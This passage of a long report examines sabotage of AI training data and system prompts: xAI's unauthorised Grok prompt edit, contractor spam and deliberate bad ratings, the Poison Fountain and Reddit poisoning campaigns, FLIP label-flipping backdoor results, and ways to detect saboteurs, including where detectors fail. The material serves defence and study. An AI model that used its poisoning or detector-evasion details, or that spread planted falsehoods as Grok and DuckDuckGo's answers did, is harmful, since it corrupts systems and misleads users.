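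Users noticed the same day because the replies were public and obviously off topic. An instruction that applied only to one rare disease would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer, since few users would have triggered it. A colleague who read the prompt could still have found it in minutes, whereas a slanted set of training examples can look ordinary.

Grok also questioned the number of people killed in the Holocaust that week. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) treats those answers and the replies about South Africa as part of one incident, which xAI blamed on the unauthorised edit. The Decoder (2025) reported at the time that xAI had not made clear whether the Holocaust answers had the same cause. The company's explanation therefore firmly links the edit only to the replies about South Africa.

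xAI reversed the edit and published its explanation the next day. Its staff were supposed to review every change to the prompt, and someone had circumvented that review, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also put Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where outsiders can read them.

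The promise to restrict employees implies that an employee made the edit, but xAI didn't identify anyone. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out that xAI also didn't reveal what happened to the staff involved. The only account of how the edit happened comes from xAI, which would rather blame a rogue employee than one of its own decisions. The Decoder notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised modification for an incident in February. If both explanations are true, xAI failed to secure the prompt after the first breach.

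Reviewing and publishing prompts also does little to stop an instruction that the company itself approves. In July 2025, after Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", xAI removed a directive, apparently its own, from Grok's instructions. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts and are still only predicting the next word. That might also explain why an instruction about one political topic affected answers about baseball in May.

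### How the cases fare on the four questions of proof

There is little doubt that the edit changed Grok's behaviour, which is usually the weakest part of the evidence about insiders. The model itself stayed the same, so its ordinary answers before the edit and after the reversal can be compared with its answers in between. The off-topic replies started after the edit and fit what xAI says the edit told Grok to do. Nobody degraded any data and no model was trained on anything new, so the answer to the first two questions is no. The case shows that one person with the right access can change what a chatbot tells the public, but it provides no evidence on whether bad labels would do the same.

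Tian's admission establishes that an insider deliberately interfered with training. It doesn't cover tampering with data, and a training job that someone stops produces no altered model to compare with one trained without interference.

The LlamaGen allegation comes closest to a yes on all four questions. If the former colleagues are right, an insider deliberately corrupted what a model learned from, the model trained on it for weeks, the results were plainly bad, and they improved when the author switched to a clean copy. The comparison is loose because the author was also adjusting other settings during those weeks. An accidentally damaged file would have produced the same recovery, and the former colleagues rely on code that the team traced months later to rule that out.

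The appeal may not settle whether Tian caused the trouble with LlamaGen, because that trouble began in March and ByteDance's notice covers only alleged tampering by Tian in June and July 2024.

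## Careless contractors and public claims of sabotage

In September 2026, a contractor who has rated answers for several AI companies told a reporter that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the models. First-hand accounts like this are rare, and this one included no measurement of the effect on a model. Reports of careless or dishonest work are much more common, but they usually don't show how the work affected a finished model either.

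### Contractors who used AI to train AI

OpenAI relies on contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticise the answers. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that vendors dismissed several of them for having AI do the work. It draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors. One contractor said that using AI was almost the only thing that got people removed quickly, and that vendors had caught many people doing it. According to one document, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors.

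One dismissed contractor said they had "just needed a little boost" and had not enjoyed the work. These are reasons to cut corners rather than to damage a model.

The shortcut could still do harm. Cox points to model collapse, in which models get worse after further training on AI-generated text. Edge cases may be especially vulnerable, because a chatbot that handles an unusual request badly will probably also misjudge answers to it. A contractor who copies the chatbot's judgment then brings the same weakness into the training data. But Cox's report includes no comparison of models trained with and without this work. OpenAI declined to comment on the dismissals, according to Slashdot's *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI* (2026).

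We also can't tell from the dismissals how much AI-written work got through. Mercor, which hired two of the contractors Cox spoke to, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI, but AI use is hard to confirm. One of the documents tells reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work rather than use AI-detection software, which it calls unreliable. Reviewers who do this will miss some AI use and probably accuse some honest contractors.

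### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers, had a similar but larger problem with "Bulba Experts", a programme that helped train Google's AI systems. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the programme in 2025, and Landymore summarises the magazine's findings in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*. Scale was supposed to staff the programme with experts in relevant fields, but between March 2023 and April 2024 contractors flooded it with what the documents called spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and reasoning written by GPT.

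Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers still got paid, and that some came back after Scale caught them. A former manager said nobody checked whether people had the degrees clients required, and that Scale once put 800 spammers on the manager's team.

Scale disputes the story, and a spokesperson said the company had clear safeguards to detect and remove spam before anything reached customers. If those safeguards worked, the spam cost Scale money but never reached a Google model. Inc. didn't establish that they had failed. In a passage that the blog post *AI Management* (2025) quotes, the magazine wrote only that the episode "raises the question" of whether workers without the right credentials had muddied Google's data. Landymore speculates that leftover gibberish might help explain the mistakes in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, but those summaries can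 also go wrong because they draw on bad web pages.

Gibberish is probably the least dangerous kind of careless work, since any reader can spot it. Someone without the required degree might answer a common medical question sensibly but give a plausible, wrong answer about a rare complication. An equally unqualified reviewer might then approve both. The result would look much like edge-case sabotage, even though the writer only wanted to be paid.

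Scale's records would be unreliable evidence of who had done what. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes public spreadsheets in which Scale marked contractors as "high quality", "low quality" or "cheating". Other files listed people whom Scale had "mistakenly banned". Contractors pointed out that anyone with the link could edit some of these documents. An investigator who found a contractor's name under "cheating" would need to know who had put it there and why.

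### What unreliable survey answers measure

Hershkovitz cites a finding that 25% to 35% of responses on Amazon's Mechanical Turk looked suspicious or unreliable. The finding comes from a study of opinion surveys, so it may not be a general rate of bad work. The researchers flagged a response if it came from a suspicious internet address, or if the person claimed at least two unlikely things, such as belonging to a gang and having an artificial limb.

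| Survey | Responses | Suspicious address | Two or more unlikely claims | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | 2,000 | about 20% | about 6% | about 25% |
| July 2020 | 409 | about 10% | 21% | about 27% |

The 35% comes from the 2020 survey and also includes people who wrote the date in an order unusual in the United States or didn't write a date at all.

An address counted as suspicious if, for example, it was outside the United States or appeared more than once. Such an address may mean that someone lied about where they live or took the survey twice, but it is weak evidence of whether that person could correctly label a photograph of a truck. So the 25% to 35% figure isn't an error rate for labels, and the error rate in any particular labelling project may be higher or lower.

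The unlikely claims are more relevant because some people made them on purpose, though seemingly for amusement. In 2020, over 14% of respondents admitted to giving inaccurate, joking answers in surveys.

One of the study's surveys, from June 2020, included an experiment on whether Americans judge the same economic news more favourably when their own party gets the credit. Unreliable respondents made that effect look 28% smaller than it was. The researchers didn't train a model on the answers, so they measured damage to a research finding, not to an AI system.

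In July 2020, at most about 10% of responses from people who had completed more than 1,000 tasks were suspect, compared with 35% overall. Many labels also have a right answer that an employer can check, unlike answers to opinion surveys. The Max Planck Institute's *Too Good to Be True* reports another warning about Mechanical Turk, from the doctoral researcher Margaret Webb, which is also about data for psychology studies.

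### Where the 3% to 5% estimate comes from

Hershkovitz's estimate that 3% to 5% of annotators could alter a model by working together rests partly on these surveys. A footnote to the estimate also cites *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023), but that experiment counted labels and involved no annotators.

Jha and colleagues asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in an image classifier by changing only the labels. In their method, FLIP, they first trained backdoored classifiers on images that contained a trigger, such as a faint wave pattern. They then searched for labels that would make training on ordinary images follow nearly the same course. Finally, they changed only the labels that this search marked most strongly.

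The table shows how often the trigger then produced the attacker's chosen answer. The training set was CIFAR-10, with 50,000 photographs.

| Victim network and trigger | 150 labels changed | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32, wave pattern | 12.4% | 87.2% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-18, wave pattern | 13.1% | 49.0% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| VGG-19, wave pattern | 2.3% | 21.4% | 48.0% | 69.5% |
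| ResNet-32, three altered pixels | 3.3% | 10.8% | 21.2% | 29.9% |

In the most successful case, changing 1,000 labels (2% of the total) was enough to plant a backdoor, and accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. This is strong evidence that a small number of wrong labels can work, but much weaker evidence about what a small number of people could do.

The main difficulty for a group of annotators is choosing the labels. When Jha and colleagues used simpler methods, such as picking images at random from one class, they needed roughly ten times as many labels, or about 20% of the data set. That is well above what 3% to 5% of annotators would normally handle. A person would also not think of the labels that FLIP picks. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) explains that they come from the whole training set, not one class, and that the new label is whichever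 wrong answer the backdoored classifiers favour.

Saboteurs would also have trouble getting the photographs they need. If the developer assigns photographs at random, 5% of annotators will receive about 2,500 of the 50,000, including only about 50 of the 1,000 that FLIP would choose. They could run FLIP on only their own photographs, but it works less well when its user knows less of the training data. Not knowing the developer's network matters less. When Jha and colleagues changed 1,500 labels using an attack designed for ResNet-32, it still worked 98% of the time on ResNet-18.

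Multiple ratings reduce the group's influence further. Suppose three people label each photograph, the majority decides, and honest annotators are always right. Dishonest annotators then control a label only when at least two of the three belong to their group. If they make up a share a of all annotators, the chance of that is

3a²(1 − a) + a³

which is 0.7% when a is 5%, and 0.3% when a is 3%. The group would control about 360 labels in the first case and 130 in the second, and chance would decide which ones.

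Jha and colleagues write that colluding annotators could easily mislabel a data set without anyone noticing, because honest labels are noisy too. They give this as a reason for studying the attack, but they didn't test it with people. Their attacker also has to add a trigger to an image later, so the experiment doesn't cover a naturally rare case.

The estimate of 3% to 5% combines a survey of unreliable respondents with an experiment on carefully selected labels, and neither supports that figure. The estimate could also be too high for a rare tumour if all its scans go to one specialist.

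Hershkovitz's wider warning about insiders doesn't depend on the number, but few cases support it. Hershkovitz imagines intelligence agents inserting poisoned data in foreign laboratories but doesn't name any who have done so. The study's summary calls data poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", which fits the manipulation of Wikipedia by outsiders better than anything the study reports about annotators.

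### A contractor who picked the worst answers

The contractor who admitted to sabotage is not one of the people who lost their jobs for using AI. Cox says this person worked on training for various AI companies. The contractor either chose answers at random without paying attention or deliberately chose the worst one, and doubted that it made much difference when hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Still, the contractor said it felt like "getting paid to make AI worse", according to the fuller quotation that Slashdot reproduces.

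The only source for the account is one anonymous person. If it is true, an annotator has degraded data on purpose. However, it does not establish that a developer trained on those ratings, and there is no model to compare.

The contractor's doubt is reasonable for common questions. The table shows the better answer's lead in points, calculated as log(correct ratings/wrong ratings), assuming that honest raters are right 80% of the time and everyone rates the same number of answers.

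| People rating that kind of question | All honest | One chooses at random | One always picks the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.37 |
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.21 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 1.39 | 0.62 | −0.41 |

One saboteur among 300 raters barely changes the better answer's lead over the worse one, but with only two raters, the saboteur makes the worse answer score higher. Hundreds of colleagues protect against sabotage only if they rate the same kind of question, and on a rare topic they may not.

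But this contractor describes choosing badly on anything that comes up, which is closer to indiscriminate poisoning than to singling out rare topics. The account also includes both ignoring the answers and reading them carefully to pick the worse one. A reviewer couldn't tell which had happened from one wrong rating.

Other annotators have reasons to be resentful. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, the median wage was $15 an hour, and 86% of respondents worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Just over half believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed it would replace their own. The survey's main findings don't include a rate of deliberate mislabelling. Financial hardship also gives these workers a reason not to sabotage their work, since a quarter of them already rely on public assistance and could lose their income if a vendor caught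 them.

Surveys of office workers who say they are "sabotaging" their employer's AI can't show how often people spoil training data unless the questions cover that specifically. Refusing to use the company chatbot doesn't change the model, and neither does pasting company secrets into an unapproved chatbot, though the leak may be serious.

### Poison Fountain and the outsider's route

Poison Fountain, the campaign to spoil training data, launched in January 2026. Its website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that the group wants to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) repeats an unnamed member's claim to The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major American AI companies.

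Even if that is true, the campaign as Landymore describes it doesn't use their access. Poison Fountain gives website owners links to a practically endless stream of bad data and asks them to hide the links in their pages. It hopes that AI companies' crawlers, programs that collect text from the web, will follow the links and copy the data. The member told The Register that the data consists of computer code with logic errors and other bugs. Anyone with a website can take part, whether or not they work at an AI company. The members' jobs would matter if they used them to get the data past their employers' filters.

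The plan works only if website owners join, crawlers collect the code, and the developer's filters let it through. In January, Landymore wrote that it was not yet clear how many sites would take part or whether companies could easily remove the data.

Research on those steps began to appear later in the year. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied a related route, in which outsiders post text in the public discussion sections of other people's websites. They developed HALFLIFE, a method to estimate how much planted text survives crawling and then filtering. They conclude that this is a possible way to attack pre-training, and that studies of poisoning need to check whether the poison would reach the training data.

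*Anti-AI in the Wild* (November 2026) examines Poison Fountain itself. It collected material from the project's public feed and tracked it towards a pre-training data set to see whether crawlers pick it up and filters remove it. It also tested whether the code would pass the filters of StarCoder2, a language model for programming, if someone uploaded it to public code repositories. Another tool, Slopinator, already automates such uploads. According to the paper, nobody had previously measured the output of such text and code tools in actual use. So for most of 2026, no published study had measured whether Poison Fountain's data could get into a training set, which it would have to do before it could change a model.

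The 250-document study gives the campaign less support than it may seem to, because assorted bugs have no common trigger and compete with a great deal of working code. Any effect would probably be a general decline in programming ability, which a developer would likely notice in ordinary tests.

Another anti-AI campaign apparently changed an AI system's public output, though not through training. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users an AI-generated answer saying that President Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President Vance. Users of a Reddit forum called r/poisonai had been spreading a false story that Vance had died, hoping that AI models would repeat it. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) blames both the campaign and the AI's tendency to invent connections between sources.

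DuckDuckGo uses models from companies such as Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI, and its answer drew on several web sources. A model can repeat a false page it has just read without having learned from it in training, and the error can disappear once the page is taken down. The people who planted the story were also outsiders who needed access only to Reddit.

### Why silence proves little

No company has publicly confirmed that an annotator damaged one of its models on purpose. How much that says about whether it has happened depends on how likely a successful case would be to become public. If that chance is d for each case, and the cases are independent, the chance of hearing about none of n cases is

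(1 − d)ⁿ

| Chance that one case becomes public | No report after 1 case | No report after 50 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 95% |
| 1% | 99% | 61% |
| 5% | 95% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | practically zero |

The absence of public reports therefore can't rule out a single case of sabotage unless most cases become public. It could be fair evidence against dozens of cases, but only if each had at least a few per cent chance of becoming public. Nobody knows what that chance is, and there are good reasons to think it is low.

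The people involved have little reason to disclose sabotage. A vendor that admitted to it would be telling customers it had sold them bad data, and a developer would invite questions about every product built on the model. Workers often can't speak openly. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that restrictive non-disclosure agreements make data workers afraid to act together, and Cox gave contractors anonymity because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. Even the ByteDance case became public only through social media posts, two months after the internship ended.

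A company also can't hide sabotage it doesn't know about. Neglected edge cases look like ordinary mistakes, and a vendor that notices a bad batch can protect the model by rejecting it or giving the contractor no more work, without asking why the work was bad.

If sabotage leaves no trace and companies stay quiet, the public would hear nothing whether or not saboteurs existed, so silence isn't evidence that they exist either. Even a company that wanted to publish an honest count of saboteurs might not have one. In the spreadsheets that TechRepublic describes, Scale used the single word "cheating", which could cover both people who wanted easy money and people who wanted the model to fail.

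## How neglected edge cases would be detected

Most checks on annotators measure average accuracy, so they would probably miss someone who got only the rare cases wrong. Checks aimed at the rare cases work much better and can cost less. They show errors in the data, but proving that somebody made them on purpose takes evidence about the person.

### Gold items

A *gold item* is a task with a known correct answer that the developer mixes into an annotator's ordinary work. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels. An annotator who labels 2,000 items would get about 45 gold items.

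Suppose that ten of the 2,000 items are edge cases and that the gold items have the same mix. The chance that the 45 gold items include at least one edge case is 1 − 0.995⁴⁵, or about 20%. With 100 gold items, it is 39%.

The chance may be lower in practice, because developers have good reason to choose gold items with clear answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out that if honest people would split evenly on a question, a wrong answer doesn't show whether the annotator was paying attention. They therefore use a reward model to find the pairs of answers it is most certain about. On most of the six data sets they tried, the model agreed with human raters on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. Choosing such pairs makes the test fair to annotators, but it tends to leave out unusual requests,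 where a reward model is more likely to be unsure.

A developer can write gold items separately for edge cases where experts agree on the answer, such as the question about a rare drug interaction.

Gold items also have to look like ordinary work. Liu and colleagues tested 90 annotators with two kinds of gold item. Some were real comparisons, and others were comparisons with an added instruction, such as to select the first option. Annotators who got every gold item right did better on the rest of their work than those who missed at least one, and the gap was larger when the gold items were real comparisons. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing* adds that workers notice and flag gold items when the same few keep repeating.

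Adding gold items reduces the uncertainty about who deserves to pass only slowly if annotators adjust their effort. Liu and colleagues prove that when a bonus depends on passing, annotators reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. The uncertainty then shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold items, so going from 25 to 100 cuts it by a factor of about 2.4. If annotators always worked equally hard, it would shrink exponentially. The theory describes people who want to save effort, so it doesn't cover someone who wants to spoil one rare topic, who could work hard on everything else and pass easily.

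### Estimating each annotator's errors

Developers can also have several people label the same item and compare the answers. A majority vote counts everyone equally, which is why one liar among three raters did so much damage on hard cases in the earlier example. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) described a way to weight people by their accuracy without knowing any of the right answers, which they developed for errors in patient records.

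The model assigns each annotator an error table, in which the entry Cⱼ(t, k) is the probability that annotator j chooses label k when the true label is t. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) applies the model to chatbot ratings and describes its two alternating steps.

The first step uses the current error tables to estimate the true label of each item:

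P(true label is t) = πₜ × Cⱼ(t, label from j) multiplied over every annotator j who labelled the item, divided by the sum of the same product over all possible labels

Here πₜ is the share of all items whose true label is t.

The second step uses those estimates to update the tables:

Cⱼ(t, k) = sum of P(true label is t) over the items that j labelled k / sum of P(true label is t) over all the items that j labelled

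It also resets πₜ to the average of P(true label is t) over all items. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose that 10% of scans show a tumour and that three radiologists have these error rates:

| Radiologist | Says "tumour" when there is one | Says "tumour" when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 1% |
| B | 60% | 10% |
| C | 60% | 10% |

A says "tumour" and the other two say "healthy". The product for a tumour is 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0152, and for a healthy scan it is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073. The probability of a tumour is therefore 0.0152/0.0225, or 68%, so the model's answer is "tumour", the same as A's, even though the majority said "healthy".

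The model is much less useful when errors are confined to rare cases. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) explains that it assumes the only feature of an item that affects an annotator's answer is its true label. Under this assumption, a radiologist would miss rare tumours at the same rate as common ones.

Suppose a batch of 2,000 scans includes 200 tumours, ten of them rare. An honest radiologist and a saboteur both miss 5% of the common tumours, but the honest radiologist misses 20% of the rare ones and the saboteur misses all of them.

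| Tumours the radiologist labels "healthy" | Honest radiologist | Saboteur |
|---|---|---|
| All tumours together | 6% | 10% |
| Rare tumours in a row of their own | 20% | 100% |

Giving rare tumours their own row makes the difference obvious, but somebody else has to identify them first. The model also treats annotators' errors as independent. If most annotators have never learned about the rare tumour, they will all label it "healthy", and the model will rate the one radiologist who recognises it as unreliable.

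Huang and colleagues estimated an error table for each of 227 annotators in MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers. They scored each annotator's reliability as the average chance of giving the right label, and the mean score was 0.646. Some annotators scored below 0.4, mainly because they had labelled too few comparisons for a stable estimate. An investigator who started with the lowest scores would therefore mostly find people who had labelled few comparisons.

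Acting on such estimates can also create gaps in the training data. Huang's method counted 29% of the MultiPref comparisons as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, and left the ties out of training. The resulting models mostly did better on general tests, but some of the discarded comparisons may have been edge cases on which a minority of raters was right.

Excluding annotators can change the data even more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) report in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that, in one of two rating data sets, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Some developers have avoided such filtering. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) quotes Anthropic researchers who in 2022 banned a few people for very poor work but didn't select workers by how often they agreed with others. They hoped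 that varied data would be about as good a use of money as a smaller, more carefully checked set.

### Research on adversarial annotators

An adversarial annotator can choose where to make mistakes, unlike a careless one, who makes them everywhere. *Multicategory Crowdsourcing Accounting for Plurality in Worker Skill and Intention* (2013) separates workers' skill from their intention and describes "crafty" adversaries who give wrong answers only on the harder tasks that they are able to solve, which is close to edge-case sabotage. The method relies partly on test tasks that trusted experts have labelled, so it can expose such a person only if some of those tasks are hard.

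Other methods flag annotators whose answers are unusual. *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017) describes a method that assigns penalties whenever annotators disagree. If four annotators label a scan "healthy" and one labels it "tumour", the one gets a penalty of 1 and the four get 0.25 each. One version of the method then averages each annotator's penalties over all their tasks. Removing up to ten of the worst-scoring annotators improved the accuracy of standard ways of combining labels by an average of 9.8% on five real data sets.

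Rare errors barely affect such an average. Someone who was alone in disagreeing on ten of 2,000 scans would add only 0.005 (10/2,000) to their score. An honest expert who was the only one to recognise ten rare tumours would get the same penalty.

Jagabathula and colleagues also prove a limit on any such method. When honest workers make no mistakes, k sophisticated adversaries can choose their answers so that an investigator who has only the labels can do no better than chance at distinguishing them from k honest workers.

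Traganitis and Giannakis split annotators into two groups based on how often each pair agrees. To tell which group is honest, they need either one annotator they already trust or an assumption that most annotators are honest. With K possible labels, the method needs more than K² honest annotators, which means at least five for "tumour" and "healthy". A rare disease may not have that many specialists. Rare errors are also hard to detect from agreement rates. If two annotators normally agree on 90% of 2,000 scans, chance typically moves the measured rate by about 0.7 percentage points, while ten wrong labels could lower it by at most 0.5.

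*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) describes a way to select high-quality items using a small number of the developer's own judgments. It works without an honest majority, even if the adversaries collude and know how the reliable workers behave. But it guarantees only the average quality of the selected items, which can be good even when a few rare items are badly wrong.

*Man vs. Machine* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) is the research most often cited on malicious crowd workers. It studied 28,947 accounts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, whose owners were paid to spread spam or follow customers' accounts. Its best detector used 35 features of each account, including bursts of posts less than a minute apart and unusually regular timing. The detector was 95% accurate overall and 99% accurate for people who had done more than 100 tasks. Hershkovitz cites this work in a passage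 about malicious annotators, but the workers it studied were not labelling data.

The detector also became less reliable when simulated workers adapted to it. With complete knowledge of the detector, 99% of them could evade it by changing five features, although more realistic attempts were much less successful. Similar timing records could expose an annotator who clicked through tasks without reading them, but would be little help in detecting someone who read each scan carefully and then chose the wrong label.

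### Auditing one annotator

Suppose an annotator labels 2,000 items, ten of which are edge cases, and gets only the edge cases wrong. The annotator's accuracy is 99.5%, which most employers would reward.

The developer asks an expert to recheck a random 5% of the items. The chance that those 100 items include at least one edge case is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

On average the expert sees half an edge case. If the developer instead knew which items were edge cases and gave each one an even chance of being checked, the probability of checking at least one would be

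1 − 0.5¹⁰ = 99.9%

The expert would check about five items instead of 100.

A single wrong answer proves very little, because honest annotators also make mistakes on hard cases. Assume that they get 20% of edge cases wrong, and that the expert checks all ten. The probability that an honest annotator makes exactly k errors is

C(10, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8¹⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from ten. Adding up the relevant values gives the number of false alarms to expect from 5,000 honest annotators.

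| Errors needed to raise an alarm | Chance for one honest annotator | False alarms among 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 3.3% | 164 |
| 6 or more | 0.6% | 32 |
| 7 or more | 0.09% | 4 |
| 8 or more | 0.008% | 0.4 |

If the developer flagged only people with eight or more errors, it could screen the whole workforce and expect less than one false alarm. This would take 50,000 expert checks, a tenth of the number needed to recheck 5% of everyone's work.

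The calculation assumes that all honest annotators are equally good at edge cases. If 250 of the 5,000 lacked the right training and got half of these items wrong on average, about 14 of them would reach eight errors. Differences in training would then cause far more false alarms than bad luck would. So an alarm is a reason to check someone's instructions and training before questioning their honesty.

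Developers also have to know which ten items are the edge cases. They could identify them from disagreement between annotators, a model's uncertainty, or outside records such as a biopsy result that later settled a diagnosis. These would work better than asking annotators to flag edge cases, because a saboteur would have no reason to flag them.

### Finding what is missing

None of these checks works on omission, because a reviewer can't recheck a label that nobody made.

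When the developer supplies the items, it can at least compare them with the labels it gets back and record which items each annotator skipped. But skipping is weaker evidence of sabotage than a wrong label, since the survey of American data workers found that many skip tasks because they have too little time. If 5,000 honest annotators each received ten edge cases and had a 30% chance of skipping each one, about eight annotators would skip at least eight of their ten. If the chance were 50%, about 270 would.

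Contractors who write questions, example answers or rubrics from scratch have no such list of items, so the developer has to list the cases the data should contain and count how often each one appears. Records of deployment may be a convenient starting point, such as the questions users ask or the scans a hospital takes.

If the records show that a kind of case makes up 0.5% of use, a representative set of 2,000 examples should contain about ten. A set with none would be suspicious, but only because the expected number is fairly large.

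| Expected number of examples | Chance of finding none by luck |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

If a developer tracked 1,000 kinds of case and expected five examples of each, about seven kinds would be missing by chance. For the rarest cases, counting can't distinguish neglect from bad luck, so the simplest remedy is to commission examples of whatever is missing.

Deployment records include only cases that have already happened, and a new product has no records. Independent experts can list some of the missing cases, and the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate roughly how many they missed. Suppose one pharmacist lists 40 dangerous drug interactions, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. If they worked independently, the estimated total is 40 × 30/20 = 60. Together they named 50, so about ten are missing. The true number is probably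 higher, because both pharmacists are likely to forget the same obscure interactions.

A reviewer can use the same list to find gaps in a rubric, such as the missing warning about azathioprine, by checking the rubric for each interaction on the list. This works only if different people wrote the list and the rubric.

### Testing the trained model

A developer can also look for the damage in the finished model by reporting test results separately for each subgroup. Suppose a test of 10,000 questions includes 50 about the rare tumour, and sabotage raises the model's error rate on those from 10% to 100%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.45 percentage points, while accuracy on the tumour questions falls by 90.

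Small subgroups also produce false alarms. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 4% chance of making five or more errors on 20 questions. With 100 subgroups of that size, about four would have that many errors by chance, so the developer should retest those subgroups on new questions.

Subgroup tests require someone to name the groups in advance. If nobody knows which groups to test, software can cluster test examples that the model represents similarly and rank the clusters by error rate. Jagielski's attackers used the same kind of clustering to choose their targets. The developer can find the weak clusters with one half of the test data and confirm them with the other, to avoid being misled by chance. The method can't find a group that is missing from the test data, or one whose test labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels.

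A model's poor performance on one group is not in itself a sign of sabotage, as the census experiment by Rose and colleagues showed. The next step is to find out which training data, if any, caused the poor performance.

### Tracing a fault to its source

Each training example pushes the model's parameters in some direction. An example may have helped cause a bad answer if it pushes them in much the same direction as training on that answer would. Software can score every example by this similarity and show investigators the highest-scoring ones.

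In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on preference data. They took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's public data and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers. In a second test, they reversed 4.17% to favour flattering ones. Their method found the reversed labels better than GPT-4o and several methods that look for statistical outliers did.

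The method also flagged comparisons in the original data, and human reviewers judged 47 out of 100 of these to be mislabelled. That rate may not be unusually high, because people often disagree about the labels in this data set and a random sample might also contain many disputed ones.

The method needs a small set of correct examples of the behaviour in question, so an investigator would have to know roughly what had gone wrong before starting. Min and colleagues used 2,629 comparisons for length and 171 for flattery.

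Tracing has become much cheaper. Min and colleagues compressed the record for each example from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes, which for a million examples would reduce the total from 160 terabytes to 256 gigabytes. In *Follow the Gradient* (2026), Reddy, Abbas and colleagues processed all 939,343 examples of a public fine-tuning set in about an hour on eight powerful AI chips (H100s). At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, that would cost about $16. Cost is no longer the main obstacle for fine-tuning data of this size, although Hershkovitz described tracing as immature and costly in April 2026.

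Accuracy is a bigger problem. Other researchers had fine-tuned models on code with security holes, which also made the models give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues tested whether those answers could be used to pick out the 6,000 insecure examples from 6,000 similar but secure ones. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, compared with 50% for guessing.

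Even with the better figure, an investigator couldn't pick out a few bad examples from a large data set. Suppose 90 of the 939,343 examples are bad, and the scores of good and bad examples follow bell curves of equal width. If the investigator sets the threshold so that 1% of good examples exceed it, the method flags about 9,400 good examples and 20 bad ones. With the Qwen figure, it flags the same number of good examples but only two bad ones.

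Scores are much more useful when the investigator knows who produced each example and averages the scores by person. The next table is for a contributor who produced 2,000 examples, including ten edge cases, all of them bad. It shows how many standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference) the contributor's average is above an honest person's, assuming the scores are independent.

| Examples averaged | With the Mistral figure | With the Qwen figure |
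|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Only the ten edge cases | 4.9 | 1.2 |

Averaging over all cases hides the problem, as it does with accuracy. Averaging over the edge cases alone would make the contributor stand out even among 5,000 people with the Mistral figure, but with the Qwen figure about 600 honest people would score as high by chance.

A high score also doesn't mean anybody did anything wrong. Reddy and colleagues removed the 20% of examples that pushed most strongly towards unsafe answers and trained new models on the rest. This reduced the success rate of one automated attack on the models' safeguards by up to 22% and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The removed examples included failed attempts to use software tools and arithmetic problems told as stories. A contractor who wrote such problems would have had a high score for doing what the developer asked.

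Tests of tracing methods generally use planted examples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) explains that researchers need to know the right answer to measure success, which real data sets don't provide. So these tests don't show how well tracing would identify a real insider.

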